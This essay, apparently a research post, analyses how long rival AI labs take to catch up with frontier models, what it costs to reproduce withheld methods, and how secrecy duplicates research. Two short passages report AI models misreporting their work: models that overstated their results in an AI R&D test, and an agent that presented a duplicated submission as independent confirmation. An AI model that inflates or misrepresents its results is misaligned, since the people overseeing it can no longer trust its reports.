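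These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, but that Moonshot and Zhipu would each need almost nine months from April to match Mythos Preview, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months for Zhipu. The forecast is longer because Mythos Preview was a large jump. Moonshot may have beaten that forecast. A model 93 days behind in early December would match the frontier of early September, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model almost as capable as Mythos Preview. This comparison holds only if the scores Raschka used reflect general ability.

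Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight developers are catching up with leading models faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight developers took to match the first leading models of each. Matching GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released to developers in March 2023, took nearly 17 months, until July 2024. Matching o1 took 8.5 months. In the current "agentic" era, matching Opus 4.5 took 4.8 months and matching GPT-5.2 took six. They conclude that the catch-up time halved from each era to the next.

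Three eras are too few to show a clear trend, and the first catch-up time is uncertain. In Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B had practically the same score as GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024 (119.5 against 119.6). Using that date, the three catch-up times are 11 months, 8.5 months, and about five or six months, so they still fall, but by less than half from one era to the next.

The leaders have also sped up. Cloutier and colleagues count an average of 213 days between leading releases in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Even by their dates, the leaders released a little over two models in the time followers took to catch up in each of the first two eras, and about three in the third. Each release may be a smaller step than it used to be, but followers who match an old model in fewer months are not necessarily closer to the newest one.

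Frontier labs trail each other by less than open-weight developers trail them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it on the capabilities index. The tie doesn't extend to every kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

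### Release dates and internal dates

The lag between two labs' release dates equals the real lag between their finished models, plus the time the follower waits before releasing its model, minus the time the leader waits. Suppose a leader tests a finished model for four months before releasing it, while a follower releases its own model two weeks after finishing it. If the follower's release comes four months after the leader's, the follower finished its model about seven and a half months after the leader did.

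According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the public could use Fable 5. According to Anthropic's documentation, as scaling01 notes, its employees had some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

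Cloutier and colleagues argue that long delays before release are nothing new, and the GPT-4 figure supports them. This counters the suspicion that followers only seem to be catching up faster because leaders now spend longer on safety tests. But if leaders have always held their models back for longer than followers do, the published lags have always been too short.

Epoch AI's index covers only models with enough public benchmark scores, so it usually excludes a lab's best unreleased model. The measured lag is therefore how far rivals trail the best model the leader chose to show.

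### Benchmarks flatter followers

Followers have more reason than leaders to tune their models to public benchmarks, since a good score is the easiest way to show that they have caught up. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to perform worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and that its four-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

How far a rival appears to lag depends heavily on the choice of test. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 was only seven weeks old, so on these benchmarks Moonshot seemed to have practically caught up. However, scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and that none was a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hard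 mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

The estimated lag also varies between combined indexes. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. This is partly because Anthropic has built better software around Fable, which has little to do with secret training methods. They think the rest of the reason is that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

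### Compute, distillation and method

Even a follower that learned the leader's whole method on the day of release would not match it that day. It would still have to train a model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. That is most of a four-month lag. On this arithmetic secrecy would account for about a month, or for three months if the stricter six-month figure is right. (This is crude. A follower can start its run before it has worked everything out, and it can begin from a model it already has.)

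Followers also have far less compute, which lengthens their lag even when they know what to do. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, by Epoch AI's figures. But distillation shortens the lag without revealing the leader's methods. A four-month lag is the net result of all these factors, so secrecy could have a large effect that distillation has mostly cancelled out.

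A change in American export rules may help to separate the effects of compute and method on how long rivals take to catch up. Since 19 November 2026 the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had used such data centres outside China to run Nvidia chips that they could not import. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

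The rule does not change what American labs publish or what Moonshot's researchers know. If Moonshot's forecast is right, its pace depends heavily on compute, and a longer lag in 2027 would not by itself mean that American labs had become better at keeping secrets. The comparison will be hard to interpret, though, because the US is also trying to stop distillation, and a lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and so finds methods more slowly. The forecast is also second-hand, and it concerns Moonshot's release schedule, not its distance from the leaders.

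### Very short lags

OpenAI cannot have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days or Fable 5.2 in eight, because a large training run takes much longer than that. It must have been developing its own models well before Anthropic announced either of them. The labs may have had the same ideas independently, or the ideas may have leaked between them months earlier.

If the methods leaked, OpenAI avoided some of the work of finding them, but if the two labs found them independently, both did the same work and their tied scores are a sign of that duplication. Release dates alone don't show which of these happened.

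The same doubt applies, over a longer period, to the reasoning models that followed o1. Their lag behind o1 only partly reflects how long rivals took to reproduce OpenAI's result, because some major labs would probably have built a reasoning model in 2025 even if o1 had never appeared. Before o1, OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for programs that plan ahead in games. Cloutier and colleagues say that both pointed towards reasoning models, and that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering.

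### Why a six-month lag can mean a twelve-month catch-up

Catch-up time is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. A follower six months behind could need much longer than six months, as the economist Gan (2026) explains in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on whether rival powers could agree to pause AI development.

In Gan's model, the follower progresses through its own research and by picking up knowledge that spreads from the leader. The further behind it is, the more it has left to pick up. In the simplest version, the follower's speed is a + δG, where a is its monthly progress from its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the fraction of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader.

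Suppose the leader gains one unit of capability a month and the follower stays six units behind. The follower must then also be gaining one unit a month. If 0.2 of that comes from its own research and 0.8 from the leader, δ is 0.8/6, or about 13% of the gap a month. Now suppose the leader stops.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap left | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from the leader | Total monthly gain |
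|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months. After that, it has less and less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slow research. The catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is δG/a, the ratio of learning from the leader to own research at the moment the leader stops. Here u is 4, so catching up takes about 12 months. It would have taken only six if the follower had been keeping pace entirely through its own research.

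A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead but loses much of its safety margin. In the example, if the leader drops to half speed, the gap shrinks towards 2.25 units and levels off. The follower never overtakes the leader, but if the leader later stops altogether, the follower catches up in about seven months instead of 12.

Gan's full model also lets the follower's own research speed up as its compute grows and its models improve. In this version, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Gan did not measure this share but calculated it from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the judgements of the AI Futures Project. The catch-up time is therefore an assumption of the model, not a prediction. The share is also sensitive to the assumed lag. With the catch-up time held at 12 months, the simple formula gives 94% for a four-month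 lag and 58% for an eight-month lag. Gan does show that if a follower depends heavily on the leader, it will take longer to catch up than its lag suggests.

No leading lab has ever stopped, so there is no direct test. The closest case is the period of about a year and a half after GPT-4's release in March 2023. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the frontier did not rise much above GPT-4 in that time because OpenAI was working on making its models cheaper and faster. Open-weight developers didn't match GPT-4o, the last leading model of that period, until December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release. Gan's model would predict such slow progress toward a nearly stationary frontier, but these developers were also short of compute.

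Compute also matters a great deal in the model. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because its own research is strong enough that it hardly needs the leader's. If this is roughly right, secrecy could affect two labs with the same measured lag very differently. If OpenAI stopped leaking, a large rival such as Google would lose little speed, while a small one would lose most of it.

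In the simple version, if labs halved δ and nothing else changed, the follower in the example would fall back until it was 12 months behind and then keep pace again. Measured lags have changed much less. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four while labs were disclosing less and less. Labs were already fairly secretive when the earlier period began in 2023, so this is not a comparison of openness with secrecy. Still, either the new restrictions did little to stop methods from spreading, or followers made up for them with more research and distillation, in which case secrecy raised their spending rather than their lag.

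## What it costs to reproduce a withheld method

If secrecy makes rivals spend more rather than fall further behind, the extra cost should appear in their research budgets. A lab that wants an unpublished method pays first to find out what works, then to train a model with it. Publication would save the lab most of the first cost and none of the second, so the possible saving depends on how labs divide their spending between research and training.

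### Experiments and final training runs

A final training run produces the model a company releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research compute went into these runs. Two of the three, MiniMax and Zhipu, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two columns.

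| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Other research compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Zhipu, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, models the companies never released, and synthetic data (training text written by other models). Not all of this was spent searching for a method, since a lab that copied OpenAI's recipe would still have to generate the synthetic data.

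The OpenAI row relies on documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the total to $5 billion. With three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would account for 8% of it.

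The cost of the final runs is less certain, because most of it comes from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the three highest figures gives about $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research compute. So OpenAI almost certainly spent most of that money on something other than final runs, even if the 9.6% figure is quite inaccurate.

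MiniMax's 22.6% is less certain. It includes a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Zhipu's 12.3%, though this is slightly too low because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Zhipu's disclosed figure leaves out hardware that the company owns, so its true share may be lower.

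These are all shares of spending. Final runs make up a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more during experiments, while engineers fix failed jobs or set up the next one.

In principle, a lab that knew everything OpenAI had learned could have trained OpenAI's 2024 models for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute. Denain and Wu reason that followers can learn from the leaders and should therefore put a larger share of their compute into final training runs. MiniMax seems to fit this prediction and Zhipu doesn't, but Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle it.

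The table allows a rough guess at how much followers save. For each dollar of final runs, OpenAI spent $10.40 on research compute in total, Zhipu $8.10 and MiniMax $4.40. Relative to final runs, Zhipu's costs were therefore 78% of OpenAI's and MiniMax's were 42%, or 79% if Hailuo is excluded. These savings of a fifth to three fifths are well below the nine tenths that perfect knowledge would allow. But the calculation assumes that a lab with a bigger final run needs proportionally more experiments, which may be wrong. It also counts all the followers' experiments as copying, though some were attempts to find methods that OpenAI did not have.

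In absolute terms, the followers spend much less. Zhipu spent about $190 million on everything except final runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, 24 times as much. A company that had to repeat all of OpenAI's experiments at OpenAI's scale could not have stayed within a year of the frontier on Zhipu's budget. Some of the difference is a real saving from knowing which directions to explore. The rest is because Zhipu builds smaller models and can test ideas for them on even smaller ones.

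Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. If these estimates are right, DeepSeek matched most of o1's performance with a tenth of the training compute. But neither figure includes the companies' experiments, and the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with little further training.

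### What company accounts add

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic would supply more data. Anthropic filed in October 2026 and reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This figure covers serving customers as well as training new models, as Lorica points out in *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so it gives only a ceiling on research compute.

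Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over the same twelve months, while its compute expense grew less than fourfold. This hints that serving customers didn't use most of the compute in early 2025, because serving costs rise with use. But it is only a hint, since those costs also fall as models get more efficient. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of expenses of about $9.7 billion. It classes the $4.1 billion as research compute but doesn't divide it between experiments and final runs.

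According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, and it paid close to half of the $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. These totals don't separate the cost of research from the cost of serving models.

Compute spending has grown a lot since the 2024 estimate. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If half of this is for research and final runs still take a tenth of that half, OpenAI would spend over $22 billion that year on experiments and other preparatory work. Both fractions are guesses, but even a quarter of that amount would exceed what OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024.

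The filing gives more information about the cost of being late. Lorica reports that models Anthropic had released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. If other labs' customers switch to new models as quickly, a rival that takes six months to reproduce a method will sell the resulting model mostly to people who don't need the newest one. The lost sales could easily exceed the cost of the experiments, but they don't appear in any breakdown of compute.

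### Imitation costs in older industries

Economists have measured the cost of copying more directly in manufacturing. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner collected firms' figures on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

The cost ratio varied widely between products. It was below 40% or above 90% in about half the cases, so 65% is only loosely typical. In about one case in seven, the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator. Mansfield and his colleagues attributed this to the innovator's know-how from long experience with related products, which rivals could not get from a patent or from the product itself. Patents added a median of 11% to the cost of imitation, less than one might expect.

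The 65% covers everything an imitator paid for until the product reached the market, including prototypes, factory equipment and the start of production and marketing, so it includes more than the cost of secrecy. An imitator with the innovator's complete notes would still have paid for most of these things, much as a lab with a rival's complete recipe still has to pay for a training run.

The ratio for AI could be higher or lower. The 48 innovations were products, and training recipes probably leak more slowly than products do, which should make copying more expensive. But distillation could make it less expensive, and chemical companies had nothing like it. Zhipu's 78% and MiniMax's 42% fall on either side of Mansfield's average, but both figures are rough, so this could easily be a coincidence.

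### One discovery and five labs

Suppose a leading lab spends 100 units to discover a method and four rivals want it too. Each rival spends another 100 under blind rediscovery, or 65, Mansfield's average, under informed reproduction. If the leader publishes, each rival spends 10 to get the method working on its own systems.

| How the rivals get the method | Leader | Four rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
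| Blind rediscovery | 100 | 4 × 100 = 400 | 500 |
| Informed reproduction | 100 | 4 × 65 = 260 | 360 |
| Publication | 100 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 140 |

Knowing that the method exists saves the rivals 140 units between them, and publication saves them a further 220.

The 100 is just a unit, and the 65 comes from industries that don't closely resemble AI. The 10 is an assumption. It is close to the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to final runs, but nobody has measured what a lab pays to adopt a published method. The example also assumes that all four rivals look for the method and find it.

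The savings from publication depend heavily on these inputs. If informed reproduction costs 40, the total under secrecy is 260 and publication saves 120. If it costs 90, the total is 460 and publication saves 320. If two of the four rivals each hire someone who knows the method, and so pay only 10 each, the total under secrecy drops from 360 to 250 and publication saves 110 instead of 220.

Even with the right inputs, 220 would be an upper limit on the waste from keeping this method secret, because the rivals' searches may produce more than the method itself. A rival may find a better version, or learn things about its own models that it needs for the next problem. It may also have to repeat some of the leader's experiments even if the method is published, because a setting that works on one lab's chips and data may not work on another's. The example also assumes that the leader would spend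 its 100 units either way, but a leader that expected to have to publish might not spend them.

However, the limit applies to one successful method, and most ideas that labs test fail. If all five labs each spend 100 on an idea that doesn't work, they spend 500 altogether. If the first had announced its failure and the others had believed it, the total would have been 100. Repeated failures can therefore waste more than repeated successes, since no lab has to pay to implement an idea that failed.

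### What the secrets are worth

A rival will pay for a search only if it expects the method to be worth more than the search costs. A method that saves compute is worth more to a rival that uses more compute. In Denain and Wu's data, halving the cost of final runs would have saved OpenAI about $240 million in 2024, but saved MiniMax only about $16 million in a year. Both could instead have used the method to train a better model for the same money. A $50 million search would make sense for OpenAI but not for MiniMax, which would do better to wait for the method to leak.

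Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to estimate how much better some developers' methods are than others'. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted the equation

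ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term, or "secret sauce", captures how much better one company's models do than other companies' models with the same compute and a similar release date. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

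Ten times the compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%. A method that doubled training efficiency would raise the same score to about 56%. Between the first and last parts of the period, the methods that all developers came to share had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, the developer 14% and the remainder 47%. The developer effects are large when expressed as compute. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. But at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The compute behind the top models grew about 5,000-fold,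 far more than any advantage in method.

Even given the study's findings, frontier labs' secrets could be valuable and worth the money rivals spend looking for them, mainly because compute grew at all the leading labs together. That shared growth can explain why the models of 2025 beat those of 2023, but not why one lab's model beats another's in the same month. If two labs have equal compute, a method worth a twofold gain could decide which is ahead.

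The 5,000-fold figure also overstates how fast the frontier moved, because it starts from Llama 2 70B. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was considerably better and used far more compute. Starting from GPT-4 would show much less growth in compute, and more of the improvement would probably be due to better methods.

The equation also somewhat overstates the role of compute relative to methods. C covers only the operations in the main training run, calculated from the number of parameters and the amount of text. It leaves out the experiments that showed the lab how to train such a large model without wasting the money, but the equation counts the benefit of the larger run as a benefit of compute. The data also stop in March 2025, when reasoning models were new. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the company-specific effects were somewhat larger, and shared methods were worth an 11-fold increase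 in compute rather than 7.5-fold. Secrets may therefore matter more for the skills that labs have concentrated on since.

The 60-fold advantage among smaller models is hard to interpret for a different reason. Experiments on small models take little compute, so a developer can train many versions and release the best. Mertens and colleagues suggest this as one reason developers of small models seem more efficient, although the pattern is not statistically significant. A rival could reproduce even a large advantage of this kind by running many small experiments of its own, but the result might be of little benefit in a model a thousand times larger.

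The developer term includes advantages that are not always secret, such as good engineers, good data, and the use of stronger models as teachers. Microsoft's models in this period were mostly from its small Phi series, and Microsoft said in its papers that it trained them largely on text written by other models. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that spread reflects specialised models, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company has one recipe it can apply whenever it likes.

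Small tests can also make a method look less useful than it is. Epoch AI notes that some methods, including the Transformer, save a larger share of compute at larger scales. A follower testing such a method on small models could reasonably drop it, and would have to pay for much larger experiments to see the savings the leader saw.

### Whether AI will make reproduction cheap

AI models now write most of the code at leading labs. If they could also find methods by themselves, a lab would gain very little by withholding one. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether they could. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let each spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their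 write-ups.

This is fairly close to blind rediscovery, and on this evidence AI could not yet do it cheaply. But this was only one method, and thousands of dollars is a tiny budget for a frontier lab. The percentages also can't replace the 65 in the five-lab example, because they measure how much of the benefit the models recovered, while the 65 is the cost of recovering all of it.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had already been exposed to the method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. This result is more relevant to the 10 units for implementation. If a model that has been exposed to a method can't get the whole gain from it, adopting published work takes more than reading the paper, at least for AI.

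Other evidence suggests that AI is already good at the engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the latest models usually match or beat skilled humans on its coding and optimisation tasks, which have clear scores to aim at.

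Informed reproduction has such a score because the follower knows what the leader's model can do and can check whether its own model matches it. AI will therefore probably cut the cost of reproducing a known result before it cuts the cost of blind rediscovery. In the five-lab example, the figure of 65 would fall sooner than the figure of 100.

Cheaper engineering does not make experiments cheap, though. An agent that replaces an engineer still needs chips to test its ideas, and a lab with thousands of agents will have more ideas to test. AI also lowers the leader's costs. If it halved the cost of both discovery and reproduction, the leader would spend 50 units and each rival 32.5, so reproduction would still cost 65% as much as discovery. The leader may well benefit first, since it can use its best models for its own research before giving anyone else access.

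## Whether duplicated research slows progress when spending is fixed

A lab with a fixed budget progresses more slowly when it repeats work another lab has already done. The delay is easier to work out if each lab's spending doesn't depend on what its rivals disclose, though in practice labs change their budgets in response to secrecy.

### Twenty approaches and four labs

Suppose a problem has twenty candidate approaches, exactly one of which works. All twenty look equally promising, and a lab needs a month to test one. A lab working alone is equally likely to find the right approach in any month from the first to the twentieth, so it takes (1 + 2 + … + 20) / 20 = 10.5 months on average.

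Four labs that share their results and divide up the list test four new approaches a month. They need five months at most, and (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3 months on average.

If the four labs work in secret, each in its own random order, some of their tests overlap. The chance that a given lab is still searching after k months is (20 − k) / 20, and the chance that all four are still searching is the fourth power of that. Adding up these chances for every k from 0 to 19 gives the average wait until the first lab succeeds:

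(20⁴ + 19⁴ + … + 1⁴) / 20⁴ = 722,666 / 160,000 ≈ 4.5 months

Secrecy therefore delays the discovery by a month and a half. The delay is fairly small because the labs seldom choose the same approach at first. In the first month, their four random picks cover 3.7 different approaches on average.

But if all four labs think alike, starting with the same obvious idea and working down the same list, they take 10.5 months, the same time one lab would take alone.

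| How the four labs search | Average wait for the first discovery |
|---|---|
| They share results and divide the work | 3.0 months |
| They announce failures, but each picks its next test at random | 3.3 months |
| They work in secret, in four independent orders | 4.5 months |
| They work in secret, as two pairs that each follow one order | 7.2 months |
| They all follow the same order | 10.5 months |

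Researchers at frontier labs have similar training, so the labs are probably somewhere between the third row and the last. Nobody has measured where.

Announcing failures recovers most of the lost time in the second row, but only if the labs then try different things. If they all agreed on the next most promising idea and tried it, they would still take 10.5 months. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a small case of this among four AI agents that shared notes and attempts while rewriting a software library in assembly language. Two started from the same version, chose the same next feature and submitted nearly identical code two minutes apart, for the same score. Both noticed the overlap afterwards, but that did not prevent the next one. One of them filed its result as an independent confirmation.

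*MACC* (2026) warns that large numbers of agents could waste a lot of compute on duplicated work if nothing coordinates them. Secrecy is thus only one cause of duplication, and a lab can also duplicate much of its own work.

### Stepping on toes

Economists who study growth have a standard way to describe how much extra researchers help. In the notation that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the speed of technological progress is

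Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it improves, and L is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures the return to having more people work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is 1 and has no effect if λ is 0. The economists Charles Jones and John Williams called the shortfall below 1 "stepping on toes".

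In the twenty-approach example, going from one lab to four makes discovery 3.5 times as fast if the labs share and divide the work, which corresponds to a λ of 0.90. λ is below 1 because even the luckiest search takes a full month. If the labs work in secret, discovery is 2.3 times as fast, and λ is 0.61. If they all try the approaches in the same order, λ is 0.

Estimates from real data vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many earlier studies and found an average of only about 0.2, with some signs of publication bias. At that value, four times the effort would speed up progress by about a third. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research effort by the number of workers.

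For AI, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes a λ of 0.6. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, also assumes that half of software progress comes from researchers' work and half from compute for experiments. Its return to extra researchers alone is therefore 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. Doubling the researchers without adding compute would speed up progress by 23%, or by 11% to 52% over that range.

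Forethought's 0.6 is almost the same as the figure for four secretive labs in the example, but this is a coincidence. Forethought's number is a judgement about research effort in general, including effort by colleagues who tell each other everything. Extra effort by such colleagues also brings diminishing returns, for instance because some steps have to wait for others.

This makes it hard to use λ to measure how much secrecy slows progress. Disclosure would speed up progress a lot if λ is low because labs repeat each other's work, but not much if λ is low because experiments have to happen one after another, since the researchers and chips it freed could do little to speed up that sequence.

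Even the value of λ is hard to determine from historical data. Cunningham and colleagues can measure the ratio of λ to β by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. But a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.3 gives the same ratio as a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.1, so steady growth in the past would look the same under both. If ending duplication suddenly doubled the useful research effort, progress would immediately speed up by 52% in the first case and by 15% in the second.

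In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) doubts that λ is constant. He argues that at any given time there is a ceiling on how much research people can usefully do at once. The example has such a ceiling, since a thousand labs could not find the answer in less than a month. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period and observing when the extra agents start repeating work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise criticizes the evidence, attributing much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

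### When parallel work is worth paying for

Two teams working on the same problem are not necessarily wasting money. The economist Richard Nelson studied this for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation. In a 1961 article, he advised readers to be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) quotes the passage.

Nelson's example was a hypothetical fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can pay for several prototypes and continue with the best. The last row of the table is an addition to Nelson's example, calculated from the same assumptions.

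| Strategy | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once, then continue with the better one | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once, then continue with the best one | $91 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 65.7 months |
| Two firms in secret, each finishing its own design | $180 million | 50.8 months |

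Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second makes the Air Force less likely to get stuck with a bad design. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option in the fourth row, which is to build one prototype, scrap it if it is bad and try again. That is cheaper than any of the parallel strategies but slower. Parallel work therefore costs extra, and whether it is worth paying for depends on the value of finishing early, which AI labs clearly rate highly.

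The two secretive firms are as fast as the Air Force with two prototypes, but they spend twice as much. The Air Force sees both prototypes and cancels the worse one, whereas neither firm knows which design is better, so both continue. Most of the benefit in Nelson's example comes from comparing results, and secrecy prevents labs from doing that.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) set out when parallel projects make most sense: when the advance is large, when nobody knows which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AI research clearly meets the first two conditions. It meets the third for any single small experiment, but OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments in total than on their final training runs.

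The atomic bomb is the best-known real case. Scherer recounts that the American authorities initially supported five ways of producing the material for the bomb, each with an expected cost of about $100 million in 1942. They carried four into production. The fifth, the centrifuge, was one of the favourites at the end of 1941, but it proved unworkable and they cancelled it less than a year later. A programme that had backed only the centrifuge could have lost years. But all five were part of one government programme, so the case supports trying different approaches rather than having teams keep their work secret from each other.

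Separate labs may still be better at trying different things, because their research directors have different hunches. In the example, the labs' independence saves six months (4.5 months instead of 10.5). Trammell makes the same point about AI researchers, whose biases are highly correlated if they are copies of one model. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

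Repeated work also catches mistakes. Suppose bugs make the right approach fail one test in five. Labs that share results sometimes cross the right approach off everyone's list and have to start the list again, which raises their average wait from 3 months to 4.25. For labs that search in secret, the wait rises only from 4.5 months to 5.5, because another lab may test the same approach without the bug. Secrecy now makes the wait 30% longer instead of 50%. Even if the right approach failed half its tests, sharing would still be slightly faster, at 8 months against 8.8. Labs that shared could do better still by deliberately repeating the tests they trusted least.

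### Dead ends that nobody reports

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) is the most direct economic analysis of hidden failures. In its model, two companies start work on a risky project that may be a dead end, and either can switch to a safe project with a smaller reward. On each project, only the first company to succeed gets paid. A company that learns the risky project is a dead end switches without telling its rival, because a warning would bring the rival to the safe project too.

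This wastes effort in two ways. The rival carries on with a project that can't succeed. And a company that has heard nothing for a long time begins to suspect that its rival has found a dead end and quietly left, so it may give up on a project that would have worked. In the model, the weaker company has both problems and the stronger one has only the first.

Akcigit and Liu's 2013 working paper quantifies this for drug development. The risky drug has a one-in-six chance of being sound and is worth $1.4 billion, while the safe one is worth $87 million. The stronger company gets results two and a half times as often as the weaker company. The weaker company gives up on the risky drug after 36 months without news.

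| | Failures kept secret | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|
| Company-years of risky research per successful drug | 14.9 | 11 |
| Research cost per successful drug | $499 million | $382 million |

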